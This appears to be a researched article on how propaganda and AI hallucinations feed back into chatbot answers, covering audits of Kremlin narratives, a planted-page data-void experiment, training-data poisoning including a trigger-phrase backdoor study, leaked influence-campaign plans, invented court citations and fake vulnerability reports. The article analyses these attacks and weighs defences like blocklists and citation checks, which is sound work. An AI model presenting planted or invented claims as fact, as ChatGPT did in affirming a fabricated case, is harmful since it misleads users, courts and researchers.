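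| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000, on Ukraine | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the audits used different questions and counted different things. GDI deliberately chose subjects that mainstream news didn't cover, and it counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer included a caveat that the claim was unconfirmed. Mistral's model presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated the claim, or about 20% of all its answers.

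Greene and Shapiro's figure is probably the best guide for ordinary users. It comes from 6,000 questions, and the rate was even lower for questions that didn't come from propaganda. The two also found that a model can do well on one measure and worse on another. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin claims, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

### Grooming or data voids?

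The two explanations overlap, because a propagandist can create a data void on purpose. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who invents a supplement called Ulvexa, publishes the only page about it and recommends it in a parents' forum. When a parent then asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for children, the chatbot can find only the seller's page.

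The researchers tested this by publishing one page on each of 56 subjects. ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity's Sonar Pro used, cited or listed the page in 31% of answers. The figure was 42.3% when the page was on an established site or the researchers had submitted a new site to search engines, so pages that search engines had to discover on their own appeared much less often. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited. Asking sceptical questions helped only slightly, if at all.

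These figures apply to people who already use the planted term. Someone who asks which supplements are safe for children may never hear of Ulvexa. The experiment measured whether the page appeared, not whether anyone believed it. But it suggests that a propagandist with one page on a subject nobody else covers may do better than one with a million pages on a widely covered one.

Russian state media announced that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says did not happen. GDI asked Mistral's model about the claim eight times. Some answers repeated it as fact, and at least one said there was no evidence for it. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation.

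The Latvian results don't fit either explanation well. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so a shortage of other material wasn't the main reason. The Pravda network made up only 1% of the hostile citations, most of which were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share of hostile citations did not rise before the election, although a coordinated campaign might have raised it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blame the way assistants choose sources in Russian, and found a similar pattern in Russian-language answers about Sweden's election. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified sources as belonging to a state.

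*Talking points*, an earlier audit by Maristany de las Casas (2025), also found state media in chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets.

### Has propaganda entered the training data?

Developers can stop a chatbot from retrieving a bad website overnight, but they can't easily remove what a model has learned. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive contained 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release.

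Developers filter the archive's data before training, so a model may not learn every article in it. DFRLab gave an older Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. It couldn't do the same for a Russian site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Most Pravda articles are too recent for this model to have seen, so DFRLab couldn't test whether models learn them.

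DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" therefore goes further than its evidence about Pravda. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. That experiment taught models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, which little other training text would contain. Changing what a model writes about a war is much harder, because thousands of other articles describe the same war.

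The risk may be higher in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A model trained on such data may pick up a government's version of events even if nobody published that data to influence models.

### What the leaked plans establish

In 2026, leaked files about the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions, gave the clearest evidence yet that propagandists are trying to influence chatbots. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026), an investigation by Delfi Estonia and the journalists' network OCCRP, describes a plan for a "self-filling knowledge base" aimed at Germany. Its database already held more than 200,000 pages.

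*Projects 2026*, a translation of the plan on Khodorkovsky's blog, includes a similar project for Armenia with 50,000 pages. Each project's monthly targets were to edit 100 articles, promote them in search engines and "train" six AI platforms on them. The plan doesn't explain how an outside firm would train someone else's model. "Training" may just mean getting chatbots to find the articles.

Some of what the documents describe actually existed. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, created in January. One site's article on the Armenian diaspora seems to be copied from Russian Wikipedia, with references to the end of the Soviet Union removed. Their hosting company suspended the sites in June, and Pashinyan won the election decisively.

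The files therefore establish intent, and the websites show that someone had begun the work, but neither shows that the work ever changed a chatbot's answer. Many files name no author, and a contractor has reason to exaggerate its progress to whoever is paying. The project list also doesn't mention the faked rock star videos, so it can't explain CivilNet's result.

A marketing firm working for the Israeli government ran a project similar to Russia's, according to *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026). The firm set up a fake American think tank that published more than 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants.

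### Invented cases in court filings

Chatbot falsehoods can recirculate by accident when someone copies an answer without checking it. The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which a lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

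Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found, or strongly implied, that someone had relied on material an AI system invented. It contained almost 500 cases in October 2025 and had passed 1,000 by spring 2026. Many involve people representing themselves. The database undercounts the problem because it omits invented citations that courts didn't notice or didn't write about. Its growth also measures the trend imperfectly, because more people now use AI and judges are more alert to it.

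An invented case becomes more dangerous when a judge relies on it. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that cited two nonexistent cases. In 2025 an appeals court noticed them, cancelled the order and fined the lawyer who prepared it $2,500. If nobody had appealed, the false cases would have stayed in the order, where a later lawyer or chatbot could have found them. Charlotin's count doesn't measure how often that happens.

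### Invented references in research papers

Hallucinations can also gain authority through research papers. When Google Scholar finds a reference to a work it can't locate, it may still create an entry from the citation alone. An invented paper can then appear in search results, and other authors may cite it without trying to read it.

In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text, reported finding at least 100 invented references in about 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, or roughly 1%. Several experts had reviewed each paper without catching the fake ones. One bad reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, and GPTZero benefits from publicising the problem, but anyone can check its examples by searching for the titles.

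Errors can also get into a model's training data. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and colleagues traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, where scanning software had joined words from neighbouring columns. Decades later the term appeared in papers by Iranian authors, probably because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By 2025 it had appeared in about 20 papers. The researchers found that GPT-3 and several later models completed passages with the term, while older models did not. The error was accidental, and correcting the original scans would not change what the models had learned.

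### Fabricated vulnerability reports

People who maintain free software depend on outsiders to report security flaws. Language models made it easy to write a report that looks expert but describes a flaw that doesn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, estimated in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop". Only about 5% of all reports had described real vulnerabilities. A false report can take several people hours to disprove, which leaves less time for real ones. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

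The problem has since changed, because models now find many real flaws. In autumn 2025 a researcher using AI tools sent curl a list of suspected problems that led to dozens of fixes. By spring 2026 Stenberg was describing fewer invented reports but many more reports overall, many of them good. Maintainers can therefore no longer save time by ignoring reports that sound as if a model wrote them. Asking for a demonstration works better because the maintainer can test it, for example by running a file that is supposed to crash the program.

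A mistaken report can also enter official records. In 2023 someone obtained a vulnerability number for a harmless curl bug that the project had fixed years before, and the US national vulnerability database at first rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. AI may not have been involved, but the case shows how a listing in such a database can make a claim seem credible even when the program's developers reject it.

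### Do source screening, citation checks and sanctions work?

When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But this didn't clearly change how often Claude agreed with the false claims. It agreed in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. Other sites may have carried the same claims. GDI compiles exclusion lists itself, so it has an interest in showing that they work, which makes its report of this weak result more credible.

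The effect of a blocklist also depends on which sites it covers. Blocking only the Pravda network would have removed about 1% of the hostile citations in the Latvian audit. Blocking all state media would remove far more, but readers sometimes need to know what a government has said. For state media, naming the owner in the answer seems better than blocking the source.

A legal ban on an outlet doesn't by itself keep its content out of chatbots. The EU banned RT and Sputnik in 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots still gave users access to sanctioned Russian media. Developers can also filter propaganda out of the data before training, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this for sanctioned and Pravda sites. Measuring the benefit would require training the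 same model with and without the filter, which is expensive.

Citation checks suit accidental loops better, because it's usually possible to establish whether a court case or paper exists. A clerk can look up every case in a filing, and a journal can automatically compare references with a catalogue. These checks will miss a real case that doesn't support the argument, and may flag a real but obscure book. Ordinary peer review can't replace them, as the accepted NeurIPS papers show.

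The evidence on punishment is less encouraging. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment were effective, there wouldn't be so many cases like it. Charlotin's count has kept rising since then. Penalties may still deter some people, because the number of filings written with AI has probably grown too, and nobody knows what share contain invented cases. It is also hard to tell whether ending curl's rewards reduced false reports, because the models people used to write them were improving at the same time.
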